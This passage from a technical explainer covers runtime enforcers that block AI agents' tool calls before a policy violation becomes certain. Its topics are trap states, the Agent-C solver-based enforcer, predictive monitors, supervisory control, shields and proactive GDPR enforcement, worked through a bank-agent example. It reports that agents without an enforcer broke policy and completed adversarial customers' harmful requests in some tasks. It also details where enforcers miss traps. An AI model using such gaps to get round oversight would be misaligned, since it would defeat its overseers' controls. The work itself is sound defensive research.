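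An enforcer can also replace exact values with coarser descriptions, a technique called abstract interpretation. Suppose an agent may spend at most £1,000 and must pay a £400 invoice before the session ends. It has spent £500 and proposes an optional £200 purchase. The purchase breaks no rule, but it brings the total to £700, and paying the invoice would then exceed the limit.

An enforcer that records only whether the total is within the limit can't detect that this purchase is a trap. An optimistic enforcer would allow the purchase, because some totals within the limit leave room for the invoice, and would miss the trap. A pessimistic one would refuse, because some totals within the limit leave too little room. It would avoid the trap, but it would also refuse a £50 purchase by an agent that had spent nothing. If the enforcer instead records whether the total exceeds £600, it decides every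 case correctly until the agent pays the invoice. A good abstraction therefore depends on the rules, and someone has to work out where to draw its boundaries.

Dong and colleagues give general conditions under which an abstraction is safe. If a real prefix has a satisfying continuation, its abstract version must have one too, or the enforcer will report traps that don't exist. If an abstract prefix has a satisfying continuation, some real prefix it represents must have one, or the enforcer can miss traps.

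An enforcer can also search a fixed number of steps forwards from the proposed action. If it finds a compliant completion, it can safely allow the action. If it finds none, either no compliant completion exists or the shortest one takes more steps than the search covers.

Refusing in that situation causes over-blocking. If a report needs a draft and a lawyer's sign-off and is due by the end of the session, the shortest completion after opening a case takes three steps. An enforcer that looks only two steps ahead would wrongly block the agent from opening the case.

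If the enforcer allows the action unless its search proves that every branch fails, it misses traps instead. In the bank's trap state, the agent can keep reading files without breaking a rule outright, so a search of any fixed depth leaves at least one branch unresolved.

For a finite automaton with N states, looking N − 1 steps ahead is always enough, because a shortest path never visits the same state twice. In the bank example, one step is enough. With unlimited data, there may be no depth that is always enough.

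### Agent-C: asking a solver for a completion

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that handles tool arguments with a general-purpose solver. Its rules can require one call to come before or follow another, or forbid a sequence of calls. They can also refer to arguments, the results of earlier calls, and stored data, such as who owns an order. Agent-C translates the rules and the session so far into first-order logic and passes them to the solver, Z3, which searches for values that make a formula true.

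Agent-C checks whether the session can still be completed in compliance, not just whether the next call is acceptable. Its formula fixes the events so far, including the proposed call, leaves later events open, and requires the session to end at some point. The solver then looks for later events that would make the whole session satisfy the rules. Kamath and colleagues considered requiring every continuation to comply but rejected this as too strict, because a violating continuation might never happen.

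The bank's rules can be expressed in this language, since Rule A requires one call to follow another and Rule B forbids a sequence. Agent-C should therefore refuse the "read" call in "open, read".

Agent-C can err in both directions. It discards a call unless its solver finds a solution within two minutes, so if a difficult formula takes longer, it refuses the call even if a completion exists. The solver can also find a completion that would not work in practice. The formula does not restrict what future calls will return, so the completion may depend on a login or a search that would actually fail.

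When the model stops calling tools, Agent-C checks whether the session may end there. If an obligation is still outstanding, Agent-C ends the session with an error marker. Its guarantee of compliance doesn't cover these sessions.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, which has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks with simulated customers. They added 17 retail and 17 airline tasks in which the customer tries to get the agent to break the policy. With Agent-C, every model they tested followed the policy in every task, and none completed a harmful request. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model that had the policy in its instructions, followed the policy in 93% of ordinary retail tasks and 70% of airline tasks. It also completed the harmful request in 29% of the adversarial retail tasks.

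Agent-C didn't make the agents less useful overall. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks that each agent completed without breaking the policy:

| Model and setting | No enforcer | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 76.5 | not tested | 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 42.0 | not tested | 43.5 |
| GPT-5, retail | 71.0 | not tested | 73.6 |
| GPT-5, airline | 38.0 | not tested | 42.8 |
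| Qwen3-32B, retail | 25.5 | 37.4 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 17.3 | 38.7 | 35.8 |

This measure counts a task completed by breaking the policy as a failure, which favours any effective enforcer. Agent-C also took longer, averaging 480 seconds on an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B, compared with 333 seconds without an enforcer.

These results are good evidence for exact enforcement of ordering rules, but they don't test whether anticipating traps helps. The benchmark rules that Kamath and colleagues print are "before" rules, such as identifying the customer before looking up an order. Such rules are prefix-closed, so if the agent is free to stop, checking whether a compliant completion exists gives the same answer as checking only the next call.

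Agent-C applies a similar test while the model is still writing a call. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and grammar-constrained decoding excludes any token after which the text could no longer become valid. The text so far corresponds to the prefix, and the grammar corresponds to the policy. However, Agent-C can delete tokens, whereas an enforcer can't undo a file read. On ordinary retail tasks, Qwen3-8B discarded 18 tokens per model request when Agent-C could back up to an earlier point in a call, and 257 when it had to start again from the prompt.

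*Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees* (2026) also restricts an agent by rejecting choices and drawing new ones. The agent is a graph of states in which a language model picks each next step, subject to constraints written in linear temporal logic. One constraint keeps the agent from using test data during training. Drawing again helps only while an acceptable choice remains, so such a system has to reject any step that leads into a trap state.

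## Does knowing what the agent can do next allow an earlier stop?

The searches described so far let any action follow any other, so some of the completions they find are impossible for the agent to carry out, perhaps because it lacks a tool or has to follow a fixed procedure. An enforcer with a model of the sessions that can occur can ignore those completions, and will sometimes detect several actions sooner that every possible continuation would break the policy.

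### Counting only the sessions that can occur

Let M be the set of complete sessions that the model admits. A compliant completion now has to pass two tests: the policy must allow the whole session, and the model must admit it. Relative to M,

u is a bad prefix of P if uv ∉ P ∩ M for every finite v, including the empty one.

If M contains every possible sequence, this is the same definition as before. Narrowing M can add bad prefixes but never remove one. If M′ ⊆ M, then P ∩ M′ ⊆ P ∩ M, so any completion that works under M′ also works under M. A prefix with no working completion under M therefore has none under M′.

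The extra blocks are all correct if M contains all of R, the set of sessions that can really happen, because a prefix that is bad relative to M then has no compliant continuation in reality either. If M leaves out part of R, a missing session may be the only compliant way to finish, and the enforcer will then block an action that could have led to a compliant session.

An enforcer can find the bad prefixes by running the same backward search on a product automaton. Each state of the product pairs a state of the policy automaton with a state of the model, and each action updates both. A session may end in a pair only if the policy and the model both allow it to end there. There can be as many pairs as the number of policy states times the number of model states, so a detailed model makes the search take more computation.

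Leucker, in *Sliding between model checking and runtime verification*, describes two extremes. If the model allows every sequence of events, the monitor is the ordinary three-valued one. If the model matches the program exactly, asking for a verdict before the first event amounts to model checking, which verifies all of the program's possible runs in advance. That often takes too much computation because real programs have so many states. Leucker therefore uses a model that contains every real run and some impossible ones. A monitor with this model is correct when it reports that a violation is certain, but it may report this later than it would with an exact model.

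### Removing and restoring one tool

Suppose the bank's agent loses its tool for sending reports. In the policy automaton, "send the report" was the only arrow from the pending state back to the clear state. Without it, no path leads from pending to a compliant end, so pending becomes a trap state. Previously, the enforcer let the agent open a case but blocked it from reading the file. Now it blocks the agent one action earlier, when it tries to open the case, because the agent could never send the report that the case requires.

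Now suppose the bank restores the tool but nobody updates the model. The enforcer still refuses to let the agent open a case, although "open, send" would comply with both rules. The opposite mistake is also possible, if the tool disappears and the model still includes it. The table shows how the enforcer treats an agent that wants to open a case:

| | Agent has the sending tool | Agent lacks the sending tool |
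|---|---|---|
| Model includes sending | allows it, correctly | allows it, and Rule A's violation is then certain |
| Model omits sending | blocks it, which is over-blocking | blocks it, correctly |

If the model includes steps the agent can't take, the enforcer misses some traps, but it still catches every trap it would have caught without a model. Leaving out steps the agent can take makes the enforcer stop work that the policy allows. When it is unclear whether the agent can take a step, it is therefore better to keep that step in the model, unless a missed trap would be much worse than a refused task.

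### Earlier warnings in a factory and a water heater

*Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2019) calls such a model an assumption. One of its tests uses a simulated assembly line, where bottles receive a red ingredient at the first position and a green one at the second. Every bottle at the third position must contain both. In one run, a fault at step 4 left a bottle without its red ingredient. A monitor with a model of the line reported the violation at step 6, before the bottle left the first position, while a monitor without the model reported it at step 10, when the bottle had reached the third. The earlier warning would give the factory time to remove the bottle and save the green ingredient.

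A monitor with a model of the system can also detect that an obligation with no deadline has become impossible to meet. In *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems*, Cimatti and colleagues describe a heater that must eventually bring water to 100 degrees once someone switches it on. A finite record of temperatures can't prove a violation on its own, because the water might still get hot later. But in their model, a working heater never lets the temperature fall, and faults are permanent. A drop from 20 to 10 degrees therefore means that the heater is faulty and the water will never reach 100.

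The model also helps when the heater must reach 100 degrees within seven steps. The temperature can rise by at most 20 degrees per step, so if it is below 40 after four steps, the monitor can report three steps early that the heater will miss the deadline. The same reasoning applies to a bank agent that runs indefinitely and must eventually report every case. If the agent has no sending tool, it violates the rule as soon as it opens a case, because it can never report that case.

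A true assumption about what can happen next often doesn't help a monitor decide a given rule earlier. Cimatti and colleagues took 55 common patterns of temporal rules and assumed that one kind of event would start at most twice, which meant the monitors for 15 of the patterns could reach a verdict earlier. They then ran 500 random traces for each pattern, and only five patterns had earlier verdicts on more than 50 traces.

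*Runtime Verification with Predictive Semantics* (Zhang, Leucker and Dong, 2012) uses a more limited kind of prediction. As Cimatti and colleagues summarise it, the method analyses the program's code to find events that are certain to come next, and the monitor judges the trace with those events added. These events are guaranteed to happen, whereas a system may violate an assumption. In work on concurrent programs, such as Meredith and Rosu's *Runtime Verification with the RV System* (2010), "predictive" analysis instead means using one observed run to work out whether the same events could have led to an error in a different order.

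### Releasing held actions sooner

Pinisetty, Preoteasa and colleagues, in *Predictive Runtime Enforcement* (2016), use a model for nearly the opposite purpose. Their enforcer sits between a program that emits events and another that receives them. It can hold events in memory and release them later, but it can't insert, delete or reorder them. It has to meet four requirements:

- **Soundness:** for any complete input that the model admits, the output either satisfies the policy or is empty.
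- **Transparency:** the output is always a prefix of the input, and if the input satisfies the policy, the output is the whole input.
- **Monotonicity:** the enforcer never takes back an event it has released.
- **Urgency:** the enforcer releases everything it has received as soon as the input satisfies the policy, or as soon as every continuation in the model will satisfy it at some point.

The main example is a program that writes a file one character at a time. A valid file has one or more letters from a, b and c, followed by a single end mark, either "!" or "?". Without a model of the program, the enforcer has to hold every letter until the end mark arrives, because the program might never write one. If the model allows only files with three letters and then "!", the enforcer can write each letter to disk immediately, because a valid ending is certain.

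With a slightly different model, the enforcer sometimes has to wait. Suppose whenever the second letter is "a", the third is also "a" and the program stops without an end mark. The enforcer holds the first letter until it sees the second. If the second is "b" or "c", a valid ending is certain, so the enforcer releases both letters and lets the rest through immediately. If the second is "a", it never releases any of the file.

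Pinisetty and colleagues' enforcer holds events until compliance is certain, whereas an anticipatory enforcer allows actions until a violation is certain. A model that rules out more continuations makes both compliance and violation certain in more cases, so their enforcer becomes more permissive and an anticipatory enforcer becomes stricter. Their results therefore show that a model can reduce delays, but not that it can stop an agent earlier.

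Reducing delays still matters for agents, because an agent often needs the result of one action before it can choose the next. The journal version of *Predictive runtime enforcement* (Pinisetty, Preoteasa and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which every request must receive an acknowledgement. Without a model, the enforcer holds the request until the acknowledgement arrives, but the other program can't acknowledge a request it hasn't received, so both sides wait forever. If the enforcer has a model in which every request leads to an acknowledgement, it releases the request at once. In this example, though, every session in the model already satisfies the policy, so the enforcer has nothing to prevent.

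In the largest test in the 2017 paper, a traffic-light model with 11 states and a policy with 243 states gave 2,673 pairs. Building the product and checking every pair took 0.22 seconds before the run started. During the run, each event needs only a table lookup.

### Why prefix-closed policies gain nothing here

Pinisetty and colleagues remark that a model brings no advantage if the policy is prefix-closed. Under such a policy, their enforcer can release each event immediately until one permanently breaks a rule. It never needs to hold an event, so there is no delay for a prediction to shorten.

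In the factory example, the model brought the warning forward by four steps even though the rule about bottles at the third position is prefix-closed. The monitor could report a certain violation early only because the faulty bottle reaches the third position in every run of the model that fits what the monitor has observed. If someone could stop the belt for good, the violation would no longer be certain. Pinisetty and colleagues' enforcer differs because it can cut the output short after any event, and the shortened output still complies.

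Under a prefix-closed policy, a model of what the AI agent can do next therefore allows an earlier block only if it rules out the agent stopping on its own, for example because the agent has to finish a payment or land a drone.

### When the session contradicts the model

If the model is wrong, the definitions above can let the enforcer release an invalid file. Take the model in which every file is three letters followed by "!", and suppose the program writes "a!b", which is invalid because an end mark has to come last. Without a model, Pinisetty and colleagues' enforcer would release "a!" and hold the "b" forever. With the model, it releases the "b" as well. No file in the model begins with "a!b", so every continuation in the model trivially satisfies the policy, and the urgency requirement applies. The soundness requirement doesn't forbid this, because it covers only inputs that the model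 allows.

An anticipatory enforcer has the opposite problem. Once the session has departed from the model M, no continuation belongs to M, so the enforcer treats every prefix as bad and blocks everything. An unexpected but harmless event could therefore shut down an agent.

Cimatti and colleagues avoid both problems by adding a fourth verdict, "out-of-model", to true, false and inconclusive. Their monitor gives this verdict when no run in the model fits the events so far. Suppose a rule forbids an event p, and the model allows p at most once. The first p violates the rule. The operator can then reset the monitor, which evaluates the rule afresh but keeps its record of past events. It then reports that the rule will hold from that point, because p has already happened once. If p happens again, the monitor reports "out-of-model".

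A verdict of true or false can still change to "out-of-model" as more events arrive, but never to its opposite. Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability*. They also prove that a narrower assumption always gives a verdict that is at least as specific, counting "out-of-model" as the most specific of all. They say that someone needs to refine the assumption when "out-of-model" appears. *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019), a working group's report on runtime verification, similarly suggests raising an alarm when an assumption fails.

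In the meantime, one sensible fallback is for the enforcer to drop the model of the agent and use the policy automaton alone. The policy state depends only on the events so far, so it is still correct. The enforcer can keep blocking every prefix whose continuations would all break the policy, and it loses only the earlier stops that the model provided.

However, a model that is too narrow may go undetected. In the bank example, a model without the sending tool makes the enforcer block every attempt to open a case. The agent then has no case to report, so it may never use the sending tool, which would reveal the error. The log shows only blocked actions that all look justified. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the model with the agent's actual tools or investigate the blocked actions.

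### Predictive Varanus: a rover in a nuclear store

In *Predictive Varanus*, Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro (2026) tested a recent monitor of this kind on a rover that inspects a simulated nuclear waste store. The rover visits waypoints and measures radiation at each. If a reading is orange or red, it must return to the entrance and abort the mission. The researchers reused a model of this behaviour from the design stage for two checks. An existing tool, Varanus, checks that each event fits the model and rejects the run if one doesn't. A second monitor then checks whether the runs still possible in the model all satisfy a rule or all violate it. Rejection is a separate verdict, so a departure from the model is not reported as a broken rule.

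They compared the moment of each verdict with the later moment when the trace itself made the outcome explicit:

| Situation | Verdict | Events gained |
|---|---|---|
| Normal mission | the rover will have visited every waypoint | 8 |
| Normal mission | the rover will complete the mission | 0 |
| Red or orange reading | the rover can't complete the mission | 2 |
| Red reading | the rover will abort the mission | 1 |
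| Rover carries on after a red reading | the run has left the model | 0 |

The largest gain came from a favourable verdict, when an enforcer has nothing to block. The unfavourable verdicts came two events early, but only after a dangerous radiation reading, which no enforcer could have prevented. An operator could use the warning to plan another mission. Ferrando and colleagues leave enforcement to future work, so their study shows earlier detection but does not test whether it improves outcomes.

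They also ran artificial tests in which one event settles the outcome, but a fixed series of further events must follow before the outcome shows. The monitor always gave its verdict at the deciding event. With 20 forced events after it, that was 21 events early. The gain therefore depends on how long the system would have continued after the outcome was settled.

Over 27 rover runs, monitoring took an average of 1.84 milliseconds per event, most of it for prediction. The time per event rises steeply with the size of the model. In tests on densely connected models, it was about 8 milliseconds with 50 states, 65 with 100 and more than 700 with 200. The largest model also needed about six and a half minutes of preparation. Ferrando and colleagues attribute this to their current implementation and suggest replacing the prediction component with a faster one. A language-model agent can take several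 seconds to choose a tool call, so even the slowest of these checks might be acceptable. But a realistic model of an agent's tools and data could have far more than 200 states.

### Where a model of a language-model agent could come from

Pinisetty and colleagues suggest taking models from design documents, analysis of a program's code, or algorithms that learn an automaton from observed behaviour. Each is harder for an agent built on a language model, because the agent can propose any of its tools at any step. Without further restrictions, the only safe model is one that allows every sequence of available tools. To get a narrower model that is still correct, the developer usually has to restrict the agent through its harness, the program that passes on its tool calls.

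The simplest restriction is the tool list. If the harness rejects calls to any other tool, a model built from the current list includes every action the agent can take. But the list still allows many sequences of calls. With the bank agent's three tools, there are 59,049 sequences of ten calls, and removing one tool still leaves 1,024. The list doesn't restrict the order of calls, so it produces an earlier stop only if every compliant way to finish needs a tool the agent lacks.

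A cap on the number of calls is similarly easy to enforce, and it means the agent must meet every end-of-session obligation within the cap. If the bank's agent may make ten calls, it must not open a case on the tenth, because it would have no call left for the report.

A fixed workflow limits what the agent can do next much more. Suppose that after opening a case, the agent must choose between two procedures. In the short one, it sends the report and finishes. In the long one, it reads the confidential file first. Choosing the long procedure breaks no rule, but that procedure can only end in a violation. An enforcer that uses this workflow as its model can refuse the choice, one step before the agent reads the file. If the workflow contained only the long procedure, the search would show that even the starting state is dead, and the bank could correct the workflow before using it.

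A plan that the agent commits to in advance narrows what it can do next the most, to a single sequence if the plan has no branches. An enforcer can then reject "open, read, send" before the agent has done anything, and the agent can submit "open, send, read" instead. The plan is an accurate model of what the agent can do only if the harness holds the agent to it. If the agent could have changed course after opening the case, rejecting the plan might be over-blocking, but only mildly, because no action has run and the agent can write another plan.

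A binding plan or workflow makes the agent less flexible. An agent often learns from a tool's result that a different next step would be better, but the harness would refuse that step even if the policy allowed it. The developer can add branches for the results they expect, but each branch adds continuations to the model and may delay some stops. The tool list doesn't have this drawback because it forbids nothing the agent could otherwise have done.

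Developers could also learn a model from logs of earlier sessions, without restricting the agent at all. This is the riskiest source for an enforcer that blocks only when a violation is certain, because logs are better evidence of how often an agent does something than of what it can't do. If no logged agent ever opened a case, read a second case's notes and then sent a report, that sequence may still be possible, and a model that leaves it out can make the enforcer over-block.

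## What if the enforcer cannot block everything that happens next?

An enforcer can block an agent's tool call, but it cannot choose the result of a call it allows. It also cannot stop a customer from filing a complaint, an administrator from withdrawing a permission, or a deadline from arriving. These events are uncontrollable, meaning the enforcer can observe them but not prevent them. They can push a session into a trap even if every action the enforcer allowed left some way to finish the session within the policy.

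### A search that may return a confidential file

Suppose the bank's agent also has a tool that searches the bank's records. Most results are harmless, but a search that returns a confidential result counts as reading the confidential file. Nobody knows which kind of result a search will return until it arrives.

| State when the agent searches | After a harmless result | After a confidential result |
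|---|---|---|
| clear | clear | read |
| pending | pending | trap |
| read | read | read |

"Open, search" is not a bad prefix, because if the search result is harmless, the agent can still comply by sending the report. An enforcer that blocks only bad prefixes therefore allows the search. If the result is confidential, the agent enters the trap state, and the enforcer has no chance to prevent this after allowing the search. To guarantee compliance, the enforcer has to block the search while a case is pending, even if 99 out of 100 searches would be harmless.

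The agent can often avoid this by sending the report first and searching afterwards. But if it needs the search to write the report, it has to search before it opens the case. A confidential result then puts it in the read state, where it may no longer open a case. The session complies with both rules, but nobody has dealt with the complaint.

### Treating the environment as an opponent

The usual way to find such moves is to treat the session as a game. One player chooses the actions that the enforcer can block. The other player, the environment, chooses the uncontrollable events, and the analysis assumes that it always makes the most damaging choice. A state is lost if the environment can force a violation from there. A program can find the lost states as follows:

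1. Start with the dead states, which have no path to a compliant end.
2. Add every state from which an uncontrollable event leads into the set.
3. Add every state in which the session may not end and every available action leads into the set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they add nothing.
5. During the session, block any action that leads to a state in the set.

In the bank example, the set starts with trap and breach. The program then adds the state where the agent has a case pending and is waiting for a search result, because a confidential result leads from there to the trap. It leaves out the pending state, because the agent can send the report from there. The enforcer therefore blocks one more move, searching while a case is pending.

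Adding a single uncontrollable event can force the enforcer to block much more. Suppose customers can open cases themselves through the bank's website, and the agent must send a report on each. Once the agent has read the confidential file, a new complaint would require a report that it may no longer send, so the enforcer cannot guarantee compliance from the read state. Searching from the clear state is then unsafe too, because a confidential result leads to the read state. The enforcer therefore has to forbid all reading and searching for the whole session.

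Yet if no complaint arrives between the reading and the end of the session, the agent breaks no rule. A lost state, unlike a dead state, can therefore still end without a violation. This test blocks more than the test for bad prefixes does, including some actions that would not have led to a violation.

Step 3 can miss states in which the agent can keep looping. In the pending state, for example, the agent can always open another case. If every attempt to send a report led to a lost state, the agent could still avoid the set by opening more cases, but it could never finish. To catch such states, the program also has to repeat the backward search from the compliant ends, using only the states that are left, and add to the set any state the search doesn't reach.

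### Supervisory control

Control engineers studied this problem in the 1980s for factories and communication networks. Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), describe a system that produces events on its own and a supervisor that can disable some of them but not others, such as machine breakdowns and lost data packets.

Let L be the set of event sequences that the system can produce, K the set of sequences that the engineer wants to allow, pre(K) the set of all prefixes of sequences in K, and Σᵤ the set of uncontrollable events. K is controllable if

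pre(K)Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ pre(K).

If an uncontrollable event can follow a prefix of an allowed sequence, the extended sequence must also be a prefix of an allowed sequence. The bank's policy fails this test once the agent has the search tool. "Open, search" is a prefix of an allowed session, but no allowed session begins with those two actions followed by a confidential result.

If K is not controllable, the supervisor has to enforce something stricter. Ramadge and Wonham prove that there is always a single best choice, the largest controllable subset of K. It exists because combining controllable sets gives another controllable set. Any prefix in the combined set comes from one of the original sets, which already includes whatever uncontrollable event may follow. Combining all the controllable subsets of K therefore gives the largest one. Ramadge and Wonham call the result "minimally restrictive",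 because any supervisor that allowed more would lose the guarantee. This subset can still be very restrictive, and is sometimes empty.

Ramadge and Wonham illustrate this with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each door is for either the cat or the mouse, and the supervisor can close every door except one of the cat's. The animals must never be in the same room, and it must always be possible for both to return to their starting rooms. The least restrictive solution lets either animal leave first. If the cat leaves, the supervisor shuts the mouse in its room and lets the cat roam the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves, the supervisor shuts the cat in, and the mouse may visit only the rooms it can get back from.

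If the system has m states and the specification has n, the calculation finishes within mn rounds, each of which takes polynomial time. But as with combined rules, m can grow exponentially with the number of parts in the system. Engineers can save work by building a separate supervisor for each rule, but two supervisors that each leave a way to finish may leave none when they run together. Ramadge and Wonham show that this cannot happen if every prefix that both rules allow begins some complete sequence that satisfies both. The bank's two rules fail this condition at the prefix "open, read".

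Ramadge and Wonham note that the single best solution may also not exist if there are communication delays or if events can happen simultaneously. An enforcer that learns late what other agents have done might therefore have to choose between several solutions, each allowing something the others forbid.

This kind of supervisor guarantees only that a compliant ending always remains possible. Suppose the bank's report needs a lawyer's signature, and the lawyer might never reply. The supervisor still lets the agent open a case, because the lawyer could sign. An enforcer that required compliance to be guaranteed would have to stop the agent from opening any case, which would make the agent useless for handling complaints.

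### Shields for learning systems

In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem and colleagues applied the same game to software that has to produce an output at every step, such as a traffic-light controller. Their enforcer, called a shield, can't pause the system to wait for more information. If an output would lead to a violation, the shield has to replace it immediately.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018) applies shields to systems that learn by trial and error. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces any unsafe action it chooses. Both versions rely on a simplified model of how the environment can respond. If the model covers every real response, the learner can explore without breaking the safety rule, even early in training when its choices are poor.

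A language-model agent's actions are harder to replace than a traffic light's. A traffic light has only a few possible outputs, and red is usually an acceptable substitute. If an enforcer replaced the bank agent's search with "send the report", it might send an unfinished report. Blocking the search and explaining why would usually be better, because the agent can wait.

Some rules can't hold at every step. While a case is pending, for example, the agent hasn't yet met Rule A. In *Prompt Runtime Enforcement*, Anand, Germerie Guizouarn and colleagues (2025) point out that an enforcer might then put off compliance forever, so theirs never lets a property stay false for more than k consecutive steps. They also study how to determine whether a suitable k exists. For the bank, such a limit would work like a deadline for each report.

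### Why blocking cannot meet a deadline

Time is the uncontrollable event that affects almost every agent. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, compare two rules for an enforcer that can only stop a system:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
- After a request, a delivery must follow within three time units, unless the system stops first.

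The enforcer can't prevent failures or stop the clock, but it can enforce the login rule by refusing logins until enough time has passed. It can't enforce the delivery rule, because after three time units without a delivery the system still complies, but the next tick of the clock breaks the rule.

The enforcer could avoid the violation by refusing the request. Basin and colleagues rule this out because they require an enforcer to leave compliant sessions alone, and many requests would have led to an on-time delivery. Ramadge and Wonham's method instead accepts over-blocking to guarantee compliance. If the supervisor can block requests but can't make deliveries happen, its least restrictive solution is to block every request.

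Basin and colleagues' condition for enforceability is that every violating trace contains a bad prefix ending in an action the enforcer can block. Whether a policy meets this condition can depend on a single event. One of their examples requires a system to undo its recent actions, in reverse order, after any failure. A second failure during the undoing violates the policy, so the enforcer can enforce it only if it can block failures rather than just observe them.

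At least for simple policies, developers can check whether a policy is enforceable before deploying an agent. Basin and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete if the policy is a finite automaton or a formula in linear temporal logic. It becomes EXPSPACE-complete if the formulas include time limits. For automata with an unlimited stack, such as the one for the undo rule, no algorithm can decide every case.

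### Enforcers that can act

An enforcer that can insert actions as well as block them has an alternative to missing the deadline or refusing the request. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) sorts actions into four groups: those the enforcer can both block and insert, those it can only insert (such as a delay), those it can only block (such as decrypting a file), and those it can only observe. The paper also quotes an earlier warning that an enforcer can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it.

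*Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2024) presents WhyEnf, an enforcer that can cause some actions and block others. It checks each blockable action before it happens, can respond to events it can only observe, and can also act just before each clock tick.

Their main example comes from the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. A company must delete a user's data within 30 days of a request. Suppose a user asks on day 10. WhyEnf can't block the request, so it records an obligation and waits. If the company deletes the data on its own, WhyEnf does nothing. If the data is still there on day 40, WhyEnf orders the deletion just before the clock moves to day 41. The rule has the same form as the delivery rule that Basin and colleagues found unenforceable, but here the enforcer can carry out the required action itself.

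This works only if the time between two ticks is longer than the total time the system and the enforcer need for processing and for sending two messages between them. The enforcer also has to receive events in the order in which they happened.

Hublet and colleagues tested WhyEnf on seven GDPR rules and a real log of 5,630 events over 515 days. It could enforce six of the rules. The seventh required the company to eventually use any data it collected. WhyEnf could block data use but not cause it, so the only way to guarantee compliance would have been to block all collection. Another rule required the company to eventually delete collected data but gave no deadline. WhyEnf could enforce that rule only after someone chose a deadline, which may force deletion earlier than the original rule required.

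WhyEnf kept up with all six rules when the researchers replayed the log at 400,000 times its original speed, or about 51 events per second. Its slowest response took 96 milliseconds. The researchers had no access to the original system, so the test measured speed but could not show how a company's staff or software would have reacted to the enforcer's commands.

*Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2025) presents EnfGuard, a faster successor that also handles rules involving calculations, such as raising an alert if one data centre's servers have restarted unusually often in the past 30 minutes. The enforcer doesn't need to prevent the restarts, because it can comply by raising the alert.

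| | EnfGuard | WhyEnf | EnfPoly (cannot act ahead of a deadline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies supported, out of 39 | 39 | 17 | 7 |
| Events per second on the largest GDPR rule | 810 | 25 | not supported |

EnfGuard kept up in real time on all but one of the 39 policies. It handled 20 to 200 events per second on rules with many calculations or many caused actions, and 1,000 to 14,000 on simpler ones. On the GDPR rules, it was 1.5 to 30 times faster than WhyEnf, though sometimes slower on short rules. Either tool would probably be fast enough for an agent that makes a call every few seconds.

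With an agent, it is harder to decide which actions the enforcer can sensibly carry out. Deleting a record or sending a standard alert needs little judgment, but a report to a regulator needs accurate content. If a rule leaves a value open, WhyEnf's algorithm fills in a zero, so an automatic report could satisfy the wording of Rule A without giving the regulator any useful information.

Rules can also conflict when the enforcer causes actions. Rule A might require it to send a report, while Rule B might require it to block one. Within a given policy, WhyEnf can cause or block each type of event, but not both. It could therefore uphold the bank's two rules only in a cruder way, such as by blocking all reading of the confidential file. An enforcer made for this policy could do better by sending a finished report as soon as the agent proposes a search, and then allowing the search.

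### The banker's algorithm

Designers of operating systems faced a similar choice between caution and progress long before AI agents existed. Programs that share a limited resource can deadlock, with each holding some units and waiting for units that another holds. Dijkstra called this the "deadly embrace" in *Cooperating sequential processes*, and his solution is known as the banker's algorithm. Each program declares in advance the most it may need. The resource manager grants a request only if all the programs could still finish, one after another, even if each requested its maximum.

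Suppose there are 10 units and two programs:

| | Holds | May need in total | May still ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 7 | 5 |

This state is safe because the four free units cover everything A may still request. When A finishes, it returns all its units. Eight units are then free, which is more than enough for B.

Now B requests one more unit. Granting it would leave 3 units free, but A and B might each still request 4 more. Neither program would be certain to finish, so the manager refuses, even though 4 units are free. B has to wait until A finishes or returns some units.

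The refusal may be unnecessary. If A only ever asks for 2 more units, the manager could have given one to B and still had enough for A. A would then have finished and returned 6 units, leaving 7 free for the 4 that B might still need. NYU's *Operating Systems* (2008) notes that an unsafe state is not necessarily a deadlock, and that in many unsafe states all the programs will finish if the manager is lucky. Williams College's *The banker's algorithm* explains that the algorithm assumes the worst. An unsafe state corresponds to a lost state in the game, and a deadlock to a dead state.

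Blocking does fairly little harm here, because B still gets its unit later. The bank's enforcer imposes a similar delay when it makes the agent send the report before searching. Blocking does much more harm if waiting doesn't help, as when customers can open cases at any time, so the agent may never search.

### Assuming less than the worst

An enforcer can refuse less often if it assumes a less hostile environment. In the banker's example, suppose A lowers its stated maximum from 8 units to 6. After B received its extra unit, A could ask for at most 2 of the 3 free units, so the manager would grant B's request. But if A turned out to need 8, the two programs could deadlock.

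The same trade-off appears when a tool may fail. Suppose the bank's agent is again limited to ten calls in a session, and the sending tool sometimes returns an error. To be certain of reporting every case, the agent has to leave enough calls for repeated attempts:

| Assumed number of failed attempts to send | Last call on which the agent may open a case |
|---|---|
| none | 9th |
| at most one | 8th |
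| at most two | 7th |
| no limit | never |

If the tool could fail any number of times, the enforcer could never let the agent open a case. If the enforcer assumes at most two failures, it can let the agent work normally for most of the session, but the agent is then sure of being able to send the report only if that assumption holds. A third failure could leave a case unreported at the end of the session, and by then the enforcer couldn't prevent it.

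Basin and colleagues build such assumptions into their definition of enforceability. They judge a policy against a "trace universe", the set of all traces that can occur. In their examples with deadlines, they assume little more than that time never stops. A bank could add the assumption that searches in its public folder never return confidential files. The enforcer could then allow those searches while a case is pending and block only searches of other folders.

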